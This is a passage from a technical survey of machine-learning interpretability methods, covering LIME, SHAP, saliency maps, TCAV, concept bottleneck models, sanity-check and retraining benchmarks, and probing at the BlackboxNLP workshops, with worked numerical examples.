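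1. They train the ensemble as usual and list every question that any of its trees asks, such as whether a wall is larger than a certain area.
2. They rewrite each data point as a string of yes-or-no answers to those questions.
3. They start with four rough regions. For each question, a region can require "yes", require "no" or leave the answer open.
4. They estimate how well each data point fits each region, then adjust the regions and their predictions to suit those points, and repeat the two operations until little changes. (Statisticians call this the EM algorithm.)

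On artificial data with a checkerboard pattern, the method reduced 744 regions to 4 and recovered the pattern, while the error rose from 0.01 to 0.02. The second test used eight features of 768 buildings to predict how much heating each one needs. One of the four rules predicts a heating load of 31.42 for any building whose relative compactness is at least 0.75. The other three predict loads between about 12 and 15.

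These rules are easy to read, but their error on the buildings was 20.19, about ninety times the ensemble's 0.22. Hara and Hayashi call the result reasonable because an ordinary decision tree did far worse, with 37 rules and an error of 168.19. That comparison deserves little weight because two of the tree's printed rules split relative compactness at 624.75, while the four-rule model splits it at 0.75. The mismatch suggests that someone mixed up the columns.

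The choice of four regions was also arbitrary, as the authors acknowledged. In a longer paper with the same main title, Hara and Hayashi redefined the task as finding the simplest model that is essentially equivalent to the ensemble.

### LIME's local surrogate

If four rules cannot describe a whole ensemble, they might still describe its behaviour around one building. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes this approach, and it works with any model that accepts queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that makes this sum smallest:

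L(f, g, Π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and Π_x measures how near an input is to x. L measures how much f and g disagree, giving more weight to inputs near x, and Ω penalizes complexity. According to *MeLIME* (2020), the original software uses squared differences for L, a bell-shaped curve for nearness, and a linear formula with a limited number of features for g.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the sentence "This is not bad." as an example. Suppose a black-box model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive (an invented number). The analyst deletes "not", "bad" or both, queries the model each time, and gives less weight to versions with more words missing.

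| Version | Black box | Weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| This is bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and adds 0.2 if "bad" is present. Its output is close to the black box's for the original sentence but badly wrong for "This is", which has the least weight. If the penalty allowed only one word, the best formula would keep "not".

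The positive score for "bad" looks odd because adding "bad" to "This is" lowers the black box's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The word raises the output only in combination with "not", and a linear formula has no term for combinations. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a real recurrent network's prediction for this sentence, both words also got positive weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues also make a broader case against insisting on readable models. They argue that no short list of rules could cover the vocabulary of ordinary text, let alone negation. People also differ in how much they can take in, and they mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. They add that a company can replace its model and keep the same style of explanation. They accept that explanations of different predictions may conflict, that the law may sometimes demand an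 exact explanation, and that a readable model with well-chosen features can match a black box.

Rich Caruana, an invited speaker at both WHI and the NIPS workshop in 2016, gave more weight to that last concession. In his NIPS abstract, he wrote that additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, are often at least as accurate as complex ones. One additive model, built to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, revealed surprising patterns in the data that had kept earlier complex models from being used, and its users could easily remove those patterns. An analyst using LIME would have to find such a pattern by looking at explanations for one patient at a time.

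The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Caruana's examples are tables of hospital data, while Ribeiro and colleagues' hardest cases are text, sound and images. An accurate, readable model may well exist for a table of patient records, but nobody at these workshops offered one for text.

### What counts as near

The weights in the third column of the example above were a free choice. If all four versions count equally, the score for "bad" falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If the analyst ignores "This is", it rises to 0.5. The sentence and the black box are the same in each case, and LIME's objective does not determine which score is right.

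Laugel and colleagues showed at WHI 2018 that this problem also arises with tabular data. For tables, the LIME software samples from the whole range of the data, then gives more weight to samples near the input. They argue that this lets features that matter almost everywhere hide features that matter only locally. For example, income might affect nearly every decision at a bank, while time in the job matters only for applicants close to a two-year cutoff. An explanation for one of those applicants could name income and omit time in the job.

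Laugel and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, training a random forest to tell the crescents apart. LIME approximates the border between the two predicted classes with a straight line. For three points in very different places, its lines had similar slopes and roughly followed the border's overall direction instead of its direction near each point.

They then measured local fidelity, how well the surrogate agrees with the black box inside a small sphere around the input. The score is an AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own method searches outwards from the input until it finds the nearest point that the black box classifies differently. It then samples only around that point, so that the samples are likely to include both classes, and fits the surrogate to them.

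| Data set | LIME, default | LIME, narrower weighting | Samples around the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Almost all of the improvement on the crescents came from weighting nearby samples more heavily, which any LIME user can do. On the four real data sets, moving the samples helped a lot, while the weighting barely helped. LIME scored 0.67 for credit card default, so its explanations would be a poor basis for telling customers why a bank turned them down.

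With the new method, the user must still decide how large an area around the border to sample. An explanation centred on the border is also better suited to showing what would change the decision than what produced it, and the two could differ for an applicant far from the border. Laugel and colleagues measured agreement with the black box, which does not guarantee that the explanations helped anyone.

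Some researchers divide the data in advance to avoid defining a neighbourhood for each input. *MeLIME* describes two variants that do this. K-LIME sorts the data into clusters and fits one linear model to each, while LIME-SUP divides the data with a tree. The borders between groups then determine which inputs share an explanation, so dividing the data still involves choosing which inputs count as "near".

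*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that no single level of locality is right. It proposes that users vary the neighbourhood and look at coverage, which is how much of the input space a surrogate describes. A surrogate that holds over a large area deserves more trust than one that holds only at a single point. A NIPS 2016 paper had already suggested something similar with anchor-LIME, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of a set of weights. Anchor-LIME seems the most useful answer, because the rule's conditions show the user which other inputs the explanation covers and where it stops applying, even if they don't determine how far it ought to reach.

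### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Other papers started from the properties that a fair set of scores should have. Shapley values, a game-theory rule that DeltaSHAP approximates, can divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. NIPS's *Best paper award talks* (2016) lists two winners from that year's workshop, both on feature importance. One was by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed the Shapley approach under the name SHAP.

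In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (WHI 2017), Lundberg and Lee showed that popular software for tree ensembles could give a feature less credit after its effect had grown. They used two tiny trees that estimate a patient's risk of disease. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for any patient with a cough. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction changes as follows as the symptoms of a patient with both become known.

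| What is known about the patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

In model A there are 60 points to divide. If fever comes first, it adds 20 and cough adds 40. If cough comes first, it adds 20 and fever adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so each symptom gets 30. In model B there are 65 points. Fever still adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages 30. Cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, which averages 35. Cough matters more in model B than in model A, and its score is also higher.

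The older method, which Lundberg and Lee call a path method, uses only the order in which the tree splits on features. Model A splits on fever first and cough second, so cough gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, and cough gets 25. Model B relies on cough more than Model A does, but anyone comparing these scores would conclude the opposite.

With M features, the general formula for feature i is

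φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

According to Lundberg and Lee, SHAP scores are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature has more effect. The proof assumes a definition of what the model would predict if a feature were unknown. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction over cases that share the known features, and estimate it from the proportion of training examples that went down each branch of a tree.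 A different definition can produce different scores from the same formula, so SHAP involves a choice much like LIME's choice of what counts as near.

The formula is also slow to compute directly, because the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. For trees, Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut that follows all the sets through the tree at once and tracks the share of sets of each size that reaches each leaf. A follow-up paper, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), reports that explaining one prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

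Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether people share this idea of fairness. They showed model A to 34 online workers and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This was an easy test because fever and cough play identical roles in model A. Model B would have been more informative, because its symptoms differ and people would have had to weigh them.

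The WHI paper's largest experiment used 518 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Lundberg and Lee trained 300 trees to predict each person's cognitive score from 200 measures of gene activity, then grouped people by the reasons for their predictions instead of by the measurements. Groups based on SHAP values accounted for more of the differences in cognitive scores than groups based on the path method. Ordinary clustering of the gene data did no better than chance, but it didn't use the cognitive scores, whereas the other two methods explained a model trained to predict them. The fair comparison is therefore between SHAP and the path method, and the experiment made it on only one data set, with one model.

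## Saliency maps and concept attribution on image classifiers

Lundberg and Lee's fast method for computing Shapley values works on trees, but image classifiers are usually neural networks. Computing the values directly is infeasible for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 50,176 features. Gradients take much less computation, since a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. Several researchers had proposed using gradients as explanations by 2014, when Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman presented saliency maps in the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

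### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

If S(x) is a classifier's score for one class and x is the list of pixel values, the simplest saliency map is

M(x) = ∂S/∂x

For the bank's forgery detector, the gradient measures how fast the "forged" score would change if one pixel of the payslip became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants that try to fix the gradient's weaknesses.

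One weakness of gradient saliency maps is saturation. Suppose x is the darkness of a coffee stain, and the score for "forged" equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0 because making the stain slightly darker doesn't change the score. The map would not highlight the stain, even though the stain produced the whole score.

Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline x̄, which represents the absence of the feature, to the actual input:

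IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ S′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

With a baseline of 0 (no stain), the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½, and IG = 2 × ½ = 1. That equals S(2) − S(0), the full change in the score. With a baseline of 1 (a faint stain), the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so IG is 0. Both values are correct, but they measure the change in score from different baselines, and the user has to choose which to use. Researchers often choose a black image, which would be a poor choice for payslips because black ink would match the baseline and always get an attribution of zero.

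A variant that takes less compute multiplies the gradient by the input, so the stain, with a gradient of 2 and an input of 0, gets a score of 0. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass.

Grad-CAM works on larger regions. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a set of grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight w, multiplies each grid A by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero:

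map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Averaging over noise

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where the noise εₖ has standard deviation σ

VarGrad takes the variance of the same maps instead of their average. Both produce cleaner pictures, and Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, tried to explain why at WHI 2018. They expanded each method as a series. For a single pixel, the series begin as follows:

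SmoothGrad ≈ S′ + (σ²/2) S‴ + …

VarGrad ≈ σ² (S″)² + …

Seo and colleagues concluded from the full versions that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. This is hard to accept. Averaging a function over normally distributed noise is the standard way to smooth it, so their series seems to be the smoothed gradient written in another form.

Seo and colleagues' second conclusion, that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient itself, is more useful. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies near the image. If the score is S = 5x, where x is the value of a pixel, the gradient is 5 everywhere and its variance is 0, so VarGrad gives the pixel no importance even though it clearly affects the score. They could not check their formulas on a real network because the higher derivatives take too long to compute.

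### Testing for a concept with TCAV

A saliency map covers one picture and leaves the viewer to work out what the bright pixels have in common. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask whether a concept such as stripes matters to a whole class such as zebras. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has six steps:

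1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Thirty of the concept were sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations a moved slightly in that direction: sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v.
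5. Calculate the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the sensitivity is positive for three of four zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.75. (All these numbers are invented.)

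Step 3 trains a probe, and steps 4 and 5 check whether the classifier's output is sensitive to what the probe found. Step 6 matters because even random pictures yield a vector. In one layer, that step removed a spurious result that dots were important for recognizing zebras.

Kim and colleagues used TCAV on two widely used image classifiers and found, for example, that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with its errors, as it often predicted grade 2 for grade 1 patients.

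"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" compared TCAV with saliency maps by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were correct in some training sets and unreliable in others, so a network might rely on the picture, the caption or both. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly which one a network used, and TCAV scores matched this closely. Fifty online workers then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

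This is strong evidence against using saliency maps alone to settle such a question, though it covers only three classes and two kinds of map. The comparison with TCAV is less balanced, because Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores against the networks' accuracy themselves instead of asking the workers to interpret them.

TCAV's score counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which presents attacks on concept-based tools, uses a version that averages the size of the effect. The choice of example pictures also determines what the vector represents, so someone can pick them to get the answer they want.

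### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV can only find a concept that the network has learned. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train a network to predict concepts first and then base its answer on them alone. The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns an image into a short list of concept values and f turns that list into an answer. For a knee X-ray, g might report bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and f would use them to grade the arthritis. To build the model, a researcher:

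1. labels every training image with its concepts as well as its correct answer;
2. resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept;
3. trains that layer to match the concept labels and the later layers to predict the answer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do the last step. *Independent* training fits f to the true concepts and g to the images separately. *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, mistakes included. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

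error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where a larger λ keeps the concepts closer to their human labels.

A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value, and the model will update the grade. Koh and colleagues report that correcting concepts raised accuracy considerably. The same edit would not change the answer of a network that predicts concepts as a side task, because that network does not use its concept predictions to compute the answer.

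The models were tested on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray columns give root mean square errors, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
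| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, even the joint model made more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the other two concept models were more than six percentage points worse. As the last row shows, probes on the ordinary networks predicted the concepts much less accurately, so the linear directions TCAV uses may poorly represent concepts that the network was not trained to represent.

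The bird results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so the attributes identify the species more reliably than they would if taken from a real photograph. The larger obstacle is that someone has to label the concepts for the training images. A coder would classify these models as interpretable by design, although g is still a neural network that nobody can interpret.

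### Randomising the weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the training is undone. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the first layer. After each stage, they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing.

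A second test used new networks that had been trained to memorise more than 95% of a shuffled set of training labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures, so a good explanation of their predictions should differ from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
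| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Outline of the object survives, but positive and negative scores change | The same |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained model, and found that the two looked strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may therefore think the classifier has recognised the bird, when the method has mostly traced edges in the photograph.

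Multiplication by the input explains the middle result. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the map still shows the digit's shape. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, the correlation between the integrated gradients maps for the original and randomised Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained. Defenders of integrated gradients can fairly argue that the scores did respond to the weights and that the usual way of drawing them hid the change.

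Other researchers fixed the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the shape of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map when the network was trained on random labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test more directly. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, so a correct map and a tracing of the edges can look alike. The experiments therefore used synthetic pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Plain gradients passed too, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation. The paper still accepts that an explanation must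 depend on the model. The result suggests that the original test was too harsh on guided backpropagation in some settings, though it is still hard to tell a good map from an outline on an ordinary photograph.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to saliency maps for a transformer that classifies images.

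### Removing the top-ranked pixels

The retraining test from WHI 2018 is harder to pass. The later version of the WHI paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), reports results for 18 methods on three collections of photographs. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. The table gives the average accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. A better ranking should produce a lower accuracy.

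| How they chose the pixels | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients passed the randomisation test but did worse than a random choice of pixels here, so an explanation can depend on the model and still be a poor guide to which pixels matter. SmoothGrad did no better. On the bird images, removing the pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0%, almost as high as on intact images. VarGrad did extremely well, although it does not measure the gradient directly.

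Guided backpropagation slightly beat random choice on all three datasets when Hooker and colleagues removed only 10% of the pixels, although they write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal. The basic methods did poorly partly because ranking pixels from highest to lowest score puts strongly negative ones last, even though they may matter a great deal. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, the basic methods slightly beat random choice.

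Retraining takes a lot of compute, but the results show why they thought it necessary. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet classifier was right 0.5% of the time, while a retrained one was right 63.5% of the time. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the strange appearance of the pictures.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining creates a new problem, because the positions of the missing pixels can give the new classifier extra clues. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the classifier could still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole, making a good method look bad. VarGrad's results suggest that this effect is limited, because accuracy still collapsed when VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects.

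Blurring probably distorts the test more. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a classifier can make up for scattered gaps more easily than for one large gap, which favours methods whose maps have smooth patches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a retraining test on small photographs in which Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients did badly, with no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its results to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the same bias towards blurriness in this benchmark and a related one. Smoothing a map adds no information about the classifier, so small differences between methods on this test are weak evidence of which one explains it better. The bias is a less convincing explanation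 for methods that do worse than a random choice of pixels, because random pixels are scattered too.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a different requirement at WHI 2018: similar inputs should get similar explanations. For an input x and an explanation E(x), they searched nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

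‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their explanations differ by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No particular value counts as acceptable, so the measure is useful only for comparing methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP and five gradient or occlusion methods (occlusion covers part of an image and records the change in the output). In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a dog a 0.7308 probability of being a bull mastiff. After a change that a person could hardly see, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different. On handwritten digits, small changes affected the explanations from every method, especially LIME. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search for their worst cases used 40 evaluations instead of 200, so it may have understated their instability. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling, which can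 produce different explanations for the same input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the main objection themselves, which is that a classifier may respond to background noise in one picture and ignore it in the next, so an accurate explanation should change too. They suggest that the kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see such influences, while someone trying to understand the thing it predicts needs an explanation of the model's stable behaviour. Their first experiment supports the objection, because LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable explanations of a neural network on the same kind of data. It is therefore impossible to tell from a high ratio alone whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

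### Saliency at the workshops, 2017–2023

Workshop papers were criticising saliency maps by 2017, when Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues presented *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* at the NIPS workshop on explaining and visualizing deep learning. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the paper showed that simple transformations of the input could change most saliency maps. An early version of the randomisation test appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2018.

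The WHI 2018 index by Kim and colleagues lists two papers whose titles show that they are about saliency, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper is a third on the subject. All three test or analyse existing methods, so a count of saliency papers at WHI that year largely reflects doubts about saliency. The papers that introduced TCAV and concept bottleneck models appeared at ICML's main conference, so a record based only on workshops would miss them.

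The 2020 programmes are harder to compare because ICML hosted several interpretability workshops within two days. The WHI call for papers in *ICML 2020 Workshop* (2020) emphasized interpretability in practice. *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery* (2020), for a workshop held the same day, invited visualizations among many other topics. Another workshop, XXAI, met the next day.

| Workshop | Evidence about saliency | Saliency papers |
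|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017, explaining deep learning | Kindermans and colleagues' criticism | At least 1; no full count |
| WHI 2018 | Three papers on existing methods | 3 of 17 |
| WHI 2020 | Call with a focus on practical use | No count |
| ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery, ICML 2020 | Call that includes visualizations | No count |
| XXAI, ICML 2020 | Organisers wanted to go beyond heat maps | No count |
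| Explainable AI for debugging, NeurIPS 2021 | A use for which explanations must depend on the model | No count |
| XAI in Action, NeurIPS 2023 | Call that names Grad-CAM as an example | No count |

Lists of accepted papers may still exist for workshops with "no count". Weller and colleagues' page for WHI 2020, for example, lists no accepted papers, but the workshop also had its own website. Until someone classifies the papers in these programmes, the calls for papers show only what the organisers wanted.

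It is not yet possible to tell whether saliency work declined in number or only as a share of the field. The available counts end in 2018, just as the main criticisms appeared, and the programmes up to then are too small to show a trend. The share can fall even while the number rises. If 10 of 50 papers concern saliency in one year and 15 of 200 do in a later year, the number has risen by half while the share has fallen from 20% to 7.5%.

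Saliency papers probably fell as a share of interpretability workshop papers. Researchers kept publishing saliency methods and tests of them after 2018, but new workshops on other subjects, such as ICML's mechanistic workshop in 2024, made the total much larger. Some saliency work has also moved to workshops with other names. For example, the current text of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists the ICML 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop as its venue and describes feature attribution as a foundation of mechanistic research.

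## Probing and attention analysis at language workshops from 2018

While some researchers at WHI were testing methods that highlight an image classifier's most important pixels, language researchers wanted to know what a network had learned about grammar. Older language systems often used linguistic features chosen by people, such as whether a word is a noun. According to Belinkov and Glass (2018) in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, much of the new research examined how neural networks capture those same concepts. A network that learns from plain text never sees a list of nouns, so researchers have to test its behaviour or look at its activations to find out whether it distinguishes nouns from other words. By November 2018 enough people were doing this to fill a workshop, BlackboxNLP, almost six years before ICML's first workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

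### The first BlackboxNLP

Alishahi and colleagues received 75 submissions for the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop, and more than 600 people at EMNLP signed up for it. Their introduction to the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018), gives the number as 76. The contents pages list 33 full papers and 23 extended abstracts, while WHI accepted 17 papers that year.

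At least eight of the 56 entries trained probes, but only one has "probing" in its title. Researchers had not settled on a name for the method. Alishahi and colleagues list four: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

Many other papers tested behaviour. Jaap Jumelet and Dieuwke Hupkes studied words like "any", which fits in "I did not eat any cookies" but not in "I ate any cookies". Their recurrent network detected where such words can appear, though less well when the "not" was further away. Some researchers combined behavioural tests with probing. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018), found that recurrent networks were worse at making Basque verbs agree with their subjects than earlier work on English had suggested. Their probes gave some evidence that the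 network relied on nearby words instead of sentence structure.

Language researchers also borrowed methods from image research. Andreas Krug and Sebastian Stober applied saliency methods to a speech recogniser but rarely found interpretable patterns, perhaps because even experts struggle to read a picture of a sound. Another paper fitted if–then rules to a text classifier. The programme therefore included most of the methods at WHI, along with a large group of papers on models' internals that WHI lacked.

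### From recurrent networks to generative models

Most of the language models studied at the first workshop were recurrent. Alishahi and colleagues mention two papers on transformers, both about translation systems. In October 2018, too late for that year's submissions, Google researchers released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. Generative models such as GPT-2 instead predict the next word from the words before it, so they can write text.

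BERT first appears in paper titles in *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019). A year later, counting puns such as "BERTnesia", a quarter of titles include it in *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020). The last two rows of the table come from *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The table excludes extended abstracts.

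| Year | Papers | Title names a recurrent network | Title names BERT | Title names another transformer or self-attention | Title names large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Researchers moved away from recurrent networks over about two years. The move to generative models is harder to date, partly because the sample skips 2021 and 2022 and some researchers also apply the term "large language model" to BERT. The 2024 abstracts are clearer, since many name generative models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Titles often omit the models studied. For example, Hamidreza Amirzadeh and colleagues compared BERT with GPT-2 in a 2024 paper whose title names neither.

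These papers all come from one workshop series, so a change of venue cannot explain the trend. Researchers already studying language networks switched to different ones.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled for some property, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. In a linear probe, the classifier is

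p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the model alone. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

Suppose the property is whether a sentence's subject is plural, and the layer has two activations. (The numbers here are invented.) Training gives w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activations are (2, 1), so w · a + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability of a plural subject is 0.73. The probe correctly predicts a plural subject, although the nearest noun is singular. After "The reports on the loan", the activations are (0, 1), so the sum is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the probe wrongly predicts a singular subject.

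Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP for a study of when and where a recurrent language model represents the subject's number. They then used the probe's mistakes to change the model's activations. In the example, adding w to the activations for "The reports on the loan" gives (1, 0.5) and raises the probability of a plural to 0.56. Alishahi and colleagues report that such changes also improved the model's own predictions. Unlike a probe's accuracy alone, this improvement was evidence that the model used the information.

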